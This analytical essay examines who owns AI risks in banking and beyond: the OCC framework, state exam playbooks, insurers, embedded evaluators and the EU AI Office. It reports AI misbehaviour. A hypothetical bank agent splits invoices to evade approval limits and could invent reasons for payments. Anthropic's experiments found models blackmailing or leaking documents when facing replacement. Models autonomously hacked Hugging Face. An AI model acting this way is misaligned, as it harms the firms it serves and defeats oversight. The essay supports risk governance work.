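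But liability gives a bank less reason to investigate when nothing has gone badly wrong, and federal examiners now have less scope to insist that it does. *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the OCC and the FDIC have finalised a rule that raises the bar for formal supervisory criticism and leaves banks with more responsibility for managing risk. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap their recent limits on criticism, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks. Examiners applying the higher bar would find it hard to criticise four payments that the bank really owed.

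### The state playbook and the OCC's framework

State supervisors produced written questions about AI before the OCC did. In September the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, their umbrella group, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*), although most of the largest banks have national charters and answer to the OCC.

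State regulators' AI exam playbook covers generative AI, which the federal guidance leaves out (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026). By mid-November the states were making AI part of routine supervision, with more concrete expectations for how banks document their use of AI, manage its risks and protect consumers (PYMNTS, *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process*, 2026). Federal agencies spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026), and state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction.

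Banks can also use voluntary resources. In February the Treasury issued the first two of six planned resources, an AI lexicon and a risk management framework for financial services (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026, *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks*).

*Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin the OCC issued on 4 November, sets out the agency's own framework for examiners. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general, so the framework covers systems that banks already use. The OCC considers it more applicable to generative and agentic AI than to older models, so it partly fills the gap left in April. The agency used AI to help prepare the framework.

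Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) explains that the framework is a resource for examiners and sets no new expectations for banks. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. For example, the OCC says that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. Examiners should expect a bank to manage the operational, compliance and credit risks that AI adds alongside its existing risks of those kinds, and should not treat AI as a separate risk category.

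Sixteen components cover subjects such as testing, vendors, privacy and internal audit. The one on human oversight distinguishes two arrangements, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). With a human in the loop, a person approves an action before the agent takes it. With a human on the loop, a person watches the agent and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. A bank can choose between them based on the possible consequences, how easily it could reverse the action, how independently the agent works and how many actions the agent takes.

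Under this scheme, the bank could let its agent pay small invoices while someone watches, and require approval for large ones. The agent evaded roughly this arrangement. Before launch, the bank may also write down what the agent is not designed to do, which systems it can reach, and when a person should review or suspend it. The bank could include a rule against splitting invoices, but only if someone anticipated the need for one.

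The component on performance monitoring may help more, because it suggests that banks monitor rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. An agent that splits one invoice in 10,000 has an excellent average, so monitoring would find the problem only if it covered rare events. Testing could also find it, although the OCC lets the amount and independence of testing vary with how material the use is.

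Neither misalignment nor deception appears in the framework's executive summary or the titles of its sixteen components, though both may appear in the full text. An examiner who works from the summary will ask whether the bank has defined the agent's permitted actions and who monitors it, but may not think to ask whether the agent reports its own actions truthfully.

### What a bank can learn from experiments on agents

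Safety researchers have studied that last question in simulated companies. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave models from several developers ordinary business goals and access to a fictional company's email. In some scenarios, the model learned that the company planned to replace it, or that the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal. Some models then blackmailed an executive or leaked confidential documents. Instructions not to do so reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it.

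The scenarios were contrived and left the models few other ways to reach their goals. Anthropic said at the time that it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments. The experiments show that a model can act against the company using it, but a bank can't use them to estimate how often this will happen.

The experiments' method is more useful to a bank than their blackmail scenarios. The bank's own staff know where an agent's goals conflict with the rules, such as when an urgent invoice arrives while the manager is away, or when the agent has a target for closing cases and a customer won't reply. Validators could set up these conflicts in a copy of the payment system and count how often the agent breaks a rule or misreports what it did. The experiments also give security staff a reason to separate the agent's powers, since an agent that pays suppliers, for example, doesn't need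 to read executives' email.

Anthropic has since reduced misbehaviour of this kind on one test, a set of fictional dilemmas. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. It also helped to train models on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not the results of separate audits.

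A bank that buys a model through a supplier usually can't train it like this, but the audit result should affect how it buys one. A good score on a published test may mean only that the developer trained the model on similar cases. Vendor managers should ask how the model performed in audits that differed from its training. The bank should also keep its own test cases secret from the supplier, because they become much less useful once a developer can train on them.

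The bank would have to repeat the tests when the developer changes the model, and probably when the bank gives the agent a new job. In a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". A model that behaves well as a customer service agent may not behave well when it has authority over payments.

Validators seem the natural choice to run such tests because they already work independently of the staff who want to launch the agent. They would need to learn how to write scenarios and judge an agent's account of its own work, which are not much like checking a default rate. In Abbott's terms, this work is a vacancy next to their existing jurisdiction, and they might extend their knowledge to fill it. But the April guidance gives them no mandate to do so, and the OCC's framework suggests only that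 some principles of model risk management may be instructive.

### Why security teams had a ready claim

Defending against AI-assisted cyberattacks was clearly the job of security staff from the start, because they already found and fixed software flaws and had the tools and budgets to do it. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations to secure their software through a programme called Project Glasswing.

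*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. A security team could act before this was settled, because faster repairs and better recovery plans also help against human attackers. The remedies for misalignment are less attractive to a sceptical manager, because a simulation of an agent evading its limits may look like wasted effort if the agent turns out to be honest.

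Regulators also had an established way to talk about cyber risk. In the report Goodwin summarises, the OCC warned that AI was "significantly transforming" the threats banks face and increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank have pressed banks to improve their recovery plans. They also cite the security company CrowdStrike, which said someone in China had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks.

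Security teams can also claim responsibility for an agent that someone else has hijacked. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in November. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the attackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the tool, one of Binance's own, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

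Suppose attackers had hijacked the bank's agent by hiding an instruction in an invoice. The payment system could show the same four payments and the same valid login. Security staff would search everything the agent had read for the instruction. If they found it, they could block the sender, filter later invoices and narrow the agent's permissions. Otherwise, they would conclude that there had probably been no attack and close their investigation. A safety researcher would be more worried if the search found nothing, because that suggests the agent evaded the limit without outside prompting.

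### Whether the existing categories are enough

The best defence of the OCC's approach is that a bank can limit the harm an agent does without knowing why it might fail. A daily cap of $50,000 per supplier would have stopped the split payments whether the cause was an attacker, a programming error or misalignment, so the bank could impose it without taking sides in disputes about the aims of AI models. Harker (2026) similarly argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

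A separate category for AI risk could also make matters worse, because a new department would begin with little authority and few staff, and security and audit might stop watching the agent once that was another department's job. The OCC's focus on consequences draws attention to a crude agent with access to money, which a team interested only in the most advanced models might ignore.

This defence works well for limits the agent can't influence, such as a cap enforced by the payment system, but less well for human approval. If the manager had been at work, the agent could have asked for approval and invented a reason for the payment. A second approver would not help much if both relied on the same false explanation. They would need evidence from another source, such as the supplier or the warehouse. To recognise this, the bank has to consider how the agent might fail, not just how large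 the loss could be.

Sorting agents by consequence also works only if each one stays within its assigned use. The OCC's drafting model is low-risk only while all it can do is draft. If staff later connect it to email so it can send the drafts, its possible consequences change immediately, and the bank has to notice the change and reassess the model.

Many agents may also share one model, so they could all fail together. Suppose the bank has 40 agents, each able to pay out at most $50,000 a day. Each might count as fairly low-risk on its own, but if a model update makes all 40 misbehave, the bank could lose $2 million a day. Forty human clerks are very unlikely to become dishonest at the same time. The OCC's framework doesn't require banks to add up AI risk across uses, although Morrison Foerster notes that internal reports may include concentrations, so a careful bank could still spot the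 problem.

A bank could fix much of this without changing its existing categories by making one person responsible for finding out why an agent broke a rule. That person would need the power to suspend the agent and a contact at the developer who is required to respond. The OCC's framework allows for such a role, since it suggests that banks identify accountable executives and an owner for each use. But the owner of the payments agent may well be the manager who asked for it, and who would have to explain late invoices to colleagues if it were suspended.

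## Which risks does the division leave without an owner?

Responsible AI teams and frontier safety researchers could both do their jobs well and still miss risks that arise between companies, build up over decades, or appear before a model has any customers. By contrast, if a bank's payments agent evades its limits, the bank's executives are accountable.

To own a risk, a group needs a mandate, so that somebody has to explain any failure to look for the risk. It also needs the means to detect the risk before most of the harm has happened, and the power to stop or change whatever causes the harm. A fire inspector has all three. The law assigns the job, and the inspector has the right to enter a building to look for hazards and the power to close it. Different people can hold the mandate, the means and the power if they have to tell one another what they find, as when a bank's auditors report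 to a board that can suspend an agent.

The test guards against calling a risk unowned just because nobody in one's own field works on it. It doesn't measure how likely or serious the risk is, or how well an owner handles it. Only two of the six candidates below clearly fail the test.

| Risk | Mandate to look | Means to detect | Power to act | Owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents of different companies interact badly | Competition and market regulators, in some cases | Usually nobody sees both sides | Each company, over its own agent | No, outside a few markets |
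| Many companies fail together because they share a model | Financial supervisors, in part | Developers know their customers but not every use | Developers, and some supervisors | Partly |
| People gradually lose influence, or small harms build up | Nobody for the whole | No agreed measure | Governments | No |
| Models misbehave inside AI companies before release | The companies' safety staff | Improved since August 2026 | The companies' managers | Yes, with a conflict of interest |
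| People become emotionally dependent on chatbots | Developers' staff | Developers, from conversations | Developers | Yes, with a conflict of interest |
| A developer's safety measure disrupts customers | Customers' vendor managers | Little warning | Each customer, over its own backup | Partly |

### Agents that deal with other companies' agents

Suppose a billing agent at one of the bank's suppliers learns that the bank pays invoices under $50,000 the same day and larger ones after a week. It starts sending four invoices for $45,000 instead of one for $180,000, and the bank's agent pays them. Both agents have followed their own companies' rules, but no manager sees a large payment any more. The bank's auditors might catch this, since splitting invoices is an old trick. But they have no standard test for a pattern that has only just developed between two agents, and neither company can read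 the other's records.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures among AI agents by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents can collude when people need them to compete.

Microsoft researchers found another kind of problem in a simulated market where agents acting for customers dealt with agents acting for businesses (Bansal et al., *Magentic Marketplace*, 2025). All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. If real customers' agents behaved like this, businesses would compete on speed instead of quality. Testing a single agent could reveal this bias but not how thousands of businesses would respond to it.

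Competition authorities already police collusion, and stock market regulators have dealt with interacting algorithms since the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within the hour. Both can reasonably claim to cover the risk in their own areas, because they can demand records from both sides and exchanges can halt trading in a share. But when agents handle invoices, deliveries or insurance claims, nobody routinely sees both agents' logs or can stop both agents at once.

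### One model, many customers

Suppose 1,000 banks each use an AI agent that has a 1% chance of failing badly in any month. If the failures are independent, about ten agents will fail in a typical month, and even thirty would be extraordinary. If all the agents run on one model and fail for the same reason, none will fail in about 99 months out of 100, and all 1,000 will fail in the other. The average is ten a month in both cases, so each bank's validators could estimate their own bank's risk correctly without noticing that the banks would all fail together.

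Buying models from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. The larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

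Financial supervisors have the strongest claim to own this risk. EU law lets them oversee technology suppliers on which many financial firms depend, and in November 2025 they named the first 19. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. A developer knows who its customers are, but may not know that 300 of them have given its model authority over payments.

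### Harms that build up slowly

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of society without any AI seizing it:

1. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI systems take over more of what people do because they are cheaper or better at it. Each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it.
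3. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to respond to what people want.
4. Losses in one area speed up losses in others. A company with hardly any employees, for example, may lobby for laws that make replacing workers easier.

No model has to be misaligned in the usual sense, so a safety researcher who tests one model and a responsible AI team that reviews one system at a time may both find nothing wrong.

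The argument depends on how far the second step goes. Farm workers kept their political influence when machines replaced most farm labour, but they moved to jobs where employers still needed them. The worry is much more serious if AI also takes the jobs people would otherwise move to.

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes decisive catastrophes, which are sudden, like an AI takeover, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and cyberattacks weaken institutions until they collapse under a shock they would once have survived. An institution that loses 2% of its remaining capacity each year will have lost about half after 34 years, although no single year's loss would come near the thresholds in a company's safety framework. If Kasirzadeh is right, some of the harms that ethics researchers study can also lead to the catastrophes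 that safety researchers fear.

Nobody has measured either process across a whole society. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026) looked for something similar in individuals, searching 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion. Satisfaction scores would therefore be a poor way to detect the problem.

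Elected governments have the power to protect people's influence and would say that doing so is their job. But they divide the work among labour, competition, media and election authorities, none of which has to combine its findings with those of the others.

### Dependence on chatbots

A lonely person may find a chatbot patient and agreeable, spend more time with it and less with other people, and become lonelier. Training can strengthen this loop by rewarding answers that people like.

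The evidence that chatbots cause dependence is mixed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week experiment that randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But they chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

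Even a rare problem affects many people when a product has hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people.

OpenAI could reasonably claim to own this risk already, because it announced at the same time that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Google's responsibility team also studied how chatbots affect their users. A responsible AI team at a bank or insurer will seldom encounter the problem, since the people affected mostly use another company's chatbot at home.

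A developer may lose business if its users become less attached to its models, and attached users may resist efforts to reduce that attachment. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people complained that it restored the model for paying customers within days.

### Models in use before release

A developer's newest model may write code and run experiments inside the company long before customers see it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that during this period a misaligned model could run without authorisation or tamper with the training of its successor. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues that such testing could not have caught last July's attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

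That attack involved one released model and one unreleased one. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), the models attacked Hugging Face because it might hold models and data they needed to complete an internal test. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed autonomous hacks, but in those cases the models already had internet access, either by design or by mistake. In Meta's case, an independent testing company had misconfigured the system, according to an August news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, so outside testers can create this risk as well as detect it.

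OpenAI had the mandate and the power to prevent such incidents but lacked some of the means. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and not covered every run in which models used tools. Its new system inspects a model's internal activity as the model produces each piece of text, and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

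The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Earlier that month, it could no longer rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack, so it paused whatever internal work with Astra did not meet new security requirements (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

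OpenAI's safety staff can fairly claim to own this risk, and these costly steps suggest that they have some power. But the managers who decide when to end a pause also want the model finished.

### Safety measures that disrupt customers

A measure that makes a model safer can also interrupt the work of companies that use it. In the most abrupt case so far, the US ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

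Developers also make deliberate choices that burden users. Anthropic says that many users complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced security features only to a small group of testers. Later in September, OpenAI delayed a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

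A measure that reduces one group's risk can increase another's. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round its safeguards. A bank's privacy officer, who tries to have suppliers delete data sooner, may have to redo the impact assessment as a result. The safety researcher and the privacy officer both have good reasons, but neither is responsible for weighing the jailbreaks prevented against the extra exposure of customers' data.

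Vendor managers would say that they are responsible for interruptions, and they can arrange a second supplier. Lawyers also have a claim, since the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the June order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and customers to consider whether they need controls to check the nationality of people who use AI. Customers mostly lack warning. They could negotiate for notice, but a developer that has just discovered a dangerous fault may be right to act the same evening.

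### Evaluators inside the AI companies

Most of the groups that have recently claimed AI risks as their work have focused on models inside AI companies, where the risks already had an owner. Abbott's theory can explain this, because the danger has become well known and the companies now give access, and sometimes money, to people who can assess it.

METR began with a pilot, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. In October Anthropic went further and gave METR staff access similar to its own employees', as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In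 November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations, each within an agreed scope.

These evaluators have extensive access but no power to compel anything. METR's first report after the October announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose these redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers can therefore tell that evidence is missing but can't check whether it supports the conclusions, and METR acknowledges that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations.

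Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place in banks. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR also discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The lack of authority is the most serious of these problems, because METR can only report that a company withheld a document, whereas a bank supervisor can demand it.

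METR is more financially independent than an ordinary auditor. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models, as *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains. Anthropic's other evaluators include the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially, but the two companies announced a large business partnership in December 2025. Accenture therefore probably has more to lose from a critical finding than METR does. It also advises many ordinary companies on AI, which could make it one of the few organisations that know the problems of both developers and deployers.

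### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

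The accord set no deadlines before December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that by 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

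Under these dates, a company could hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to check. There is also no deadline for finishing the audit. The new internal teams may change little at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which already employ people to do this work.

The accord also leaves open which profession will do the checking. According to Anthropic, the signatories promised to work with independent "auditors or evaluators". An auditor usually compares a company's records with a standard, while an evaluator tests the model itself. As with ISO certification, a company could pass the audit with a model that deceives its users. The auditor's access, and any duty to act on the findings, will depend largely on what each company agrees to.

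Companies that use the models did not sign. Even if all six signatories keep every promise, nobody will be responsible for monitoring how a bank's agent and a supplier's agent affect each other.

### Insurers

Insurers can influence companies that no AI regulator supervises, because many businesses need insurance and insurers can refuse it or require precautions. In the nineteenth century, American insurers sent inspectors to examine the steam boilers they covered. Insurers also see applications and claims from many customers, so they might notice a pattern of failures that each customer takes for bad luck.

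The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the large insurers AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a very large loss at one company but not thousands of losses from one AI provider's mistake. In the example of the 1,000 banks, an insurer could comfortably pay ten claims a month but might fail if all 1,000 banks claimed together. Insurers are therefore most reluctant to cover the risk that most needs someone who can see across companies.

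The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched publicly in 2025, combines a standard for AI agents with tests and insurance. Its founders include former Anthropic and METR employees. They have taken knowledge from frontier safety into the market where deployers buy protection, which is close to what Abbott would predict. But insurers focus on losses that somebody can claim for, and a gradual loss of political influence would be hard to claim for.

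### Government institutes and regulators

The EU's AI Office has the broadest legal powers over model developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to a model for testing, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can fine a developer €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The European Commission says the office will still try technical discussions with developers first.

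The AI Office seems to have used its new powers within weeks. *Model access is a supply chain* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Unless, reports that the office sent developers its first information requests in late August. It asked how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The developers' names are not public.

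The AI Office can also act on some of the other risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the Office enforces the bans on manipulative and exploitative systems when one company provides both the model and the product. Those bans could cover the worst cases of chatbots designed to make users dependent on them. Companies that build products on another company's model can report suspected breaches by its developer through a dedicated channel, and developers' employees can use a confidential one.

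Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The article notes that the office's powers over these models apply to their providers, not to deployers of high-risk systems. If two companies' agents fail only in combination, and neither model breaks a rule, the office has little to enforce.

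In Britain and the United States, technical knowledge and legal power are more separate. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but it works largely through agreements with developers. The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also depends heavily on cooperation. Transformer's April article *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* criticized such testing in its headline.

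The June order shows that the US government can still stop a model within hours through export controls. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in that account, but it accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process based on technical facts. An agency that can withdraw a model needs someone who can judge whether the danger justifies the disruption.

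### Political questions and technical owners

Finding an owner for every risk may be a mistake. Chen (2023) warns in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that appeals to safety can turn a dispute about how society works into an administrative problem. Chen, policy director at the research institute Data & Society, draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American civil rights. The Truman administration promised Black Americans a right to safety from the "lawless violence" of mobs. Murakawa argues that this made violence by the police and courts look legitimate as long as officials followed the rules. Reformers ended up modernising the police when they might have challenged the system of punishment.

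Chen fears that AI policy could go the same way. People who object to constant surveillance or to the loss of workers' power may be offered audits, evaluations and risk reports instead. The systems would be better documented, but companies would still collect the same data and manage workers as before. Chen accepts that AI should be safe and that many people are making it safer.

The warning rests on one historical comparison, but it fits some of these risks well. If a government gave "gradual loss of human influence" to an office of specialists, they would probably build an index and report on it every year. But voters, unions and legislatures should decide whether to let companies automate most work. A developer's safety team can reduce the number of users who become attached to a chatbot, but it has no authority to decide whether companies should sell artificial companions to lonely people.

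When no one owns a risk, developers and their customers will usually settle how to handle it through ordinary business decisions rather than democratic debate, and the public may not learn that anybody made a choice. People could argue about OpenAI's incomplete monitoring, for example, only after the company had disclosed it.

One answer is to separate the parts of the test. A government could give specialists the mandate and the means to look for a slow harm, require them to publish what they find, and leave the power to act with elected representatives. Statistical offices already count the people out of work in this way, while politicians argue about what to do. Chen could reply that whoever designs the count also influences the argument, as a data scientist does when choosing a measure of bias for a hiring system. That is a good reason to let workers and users help decide what the specialists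 measure.
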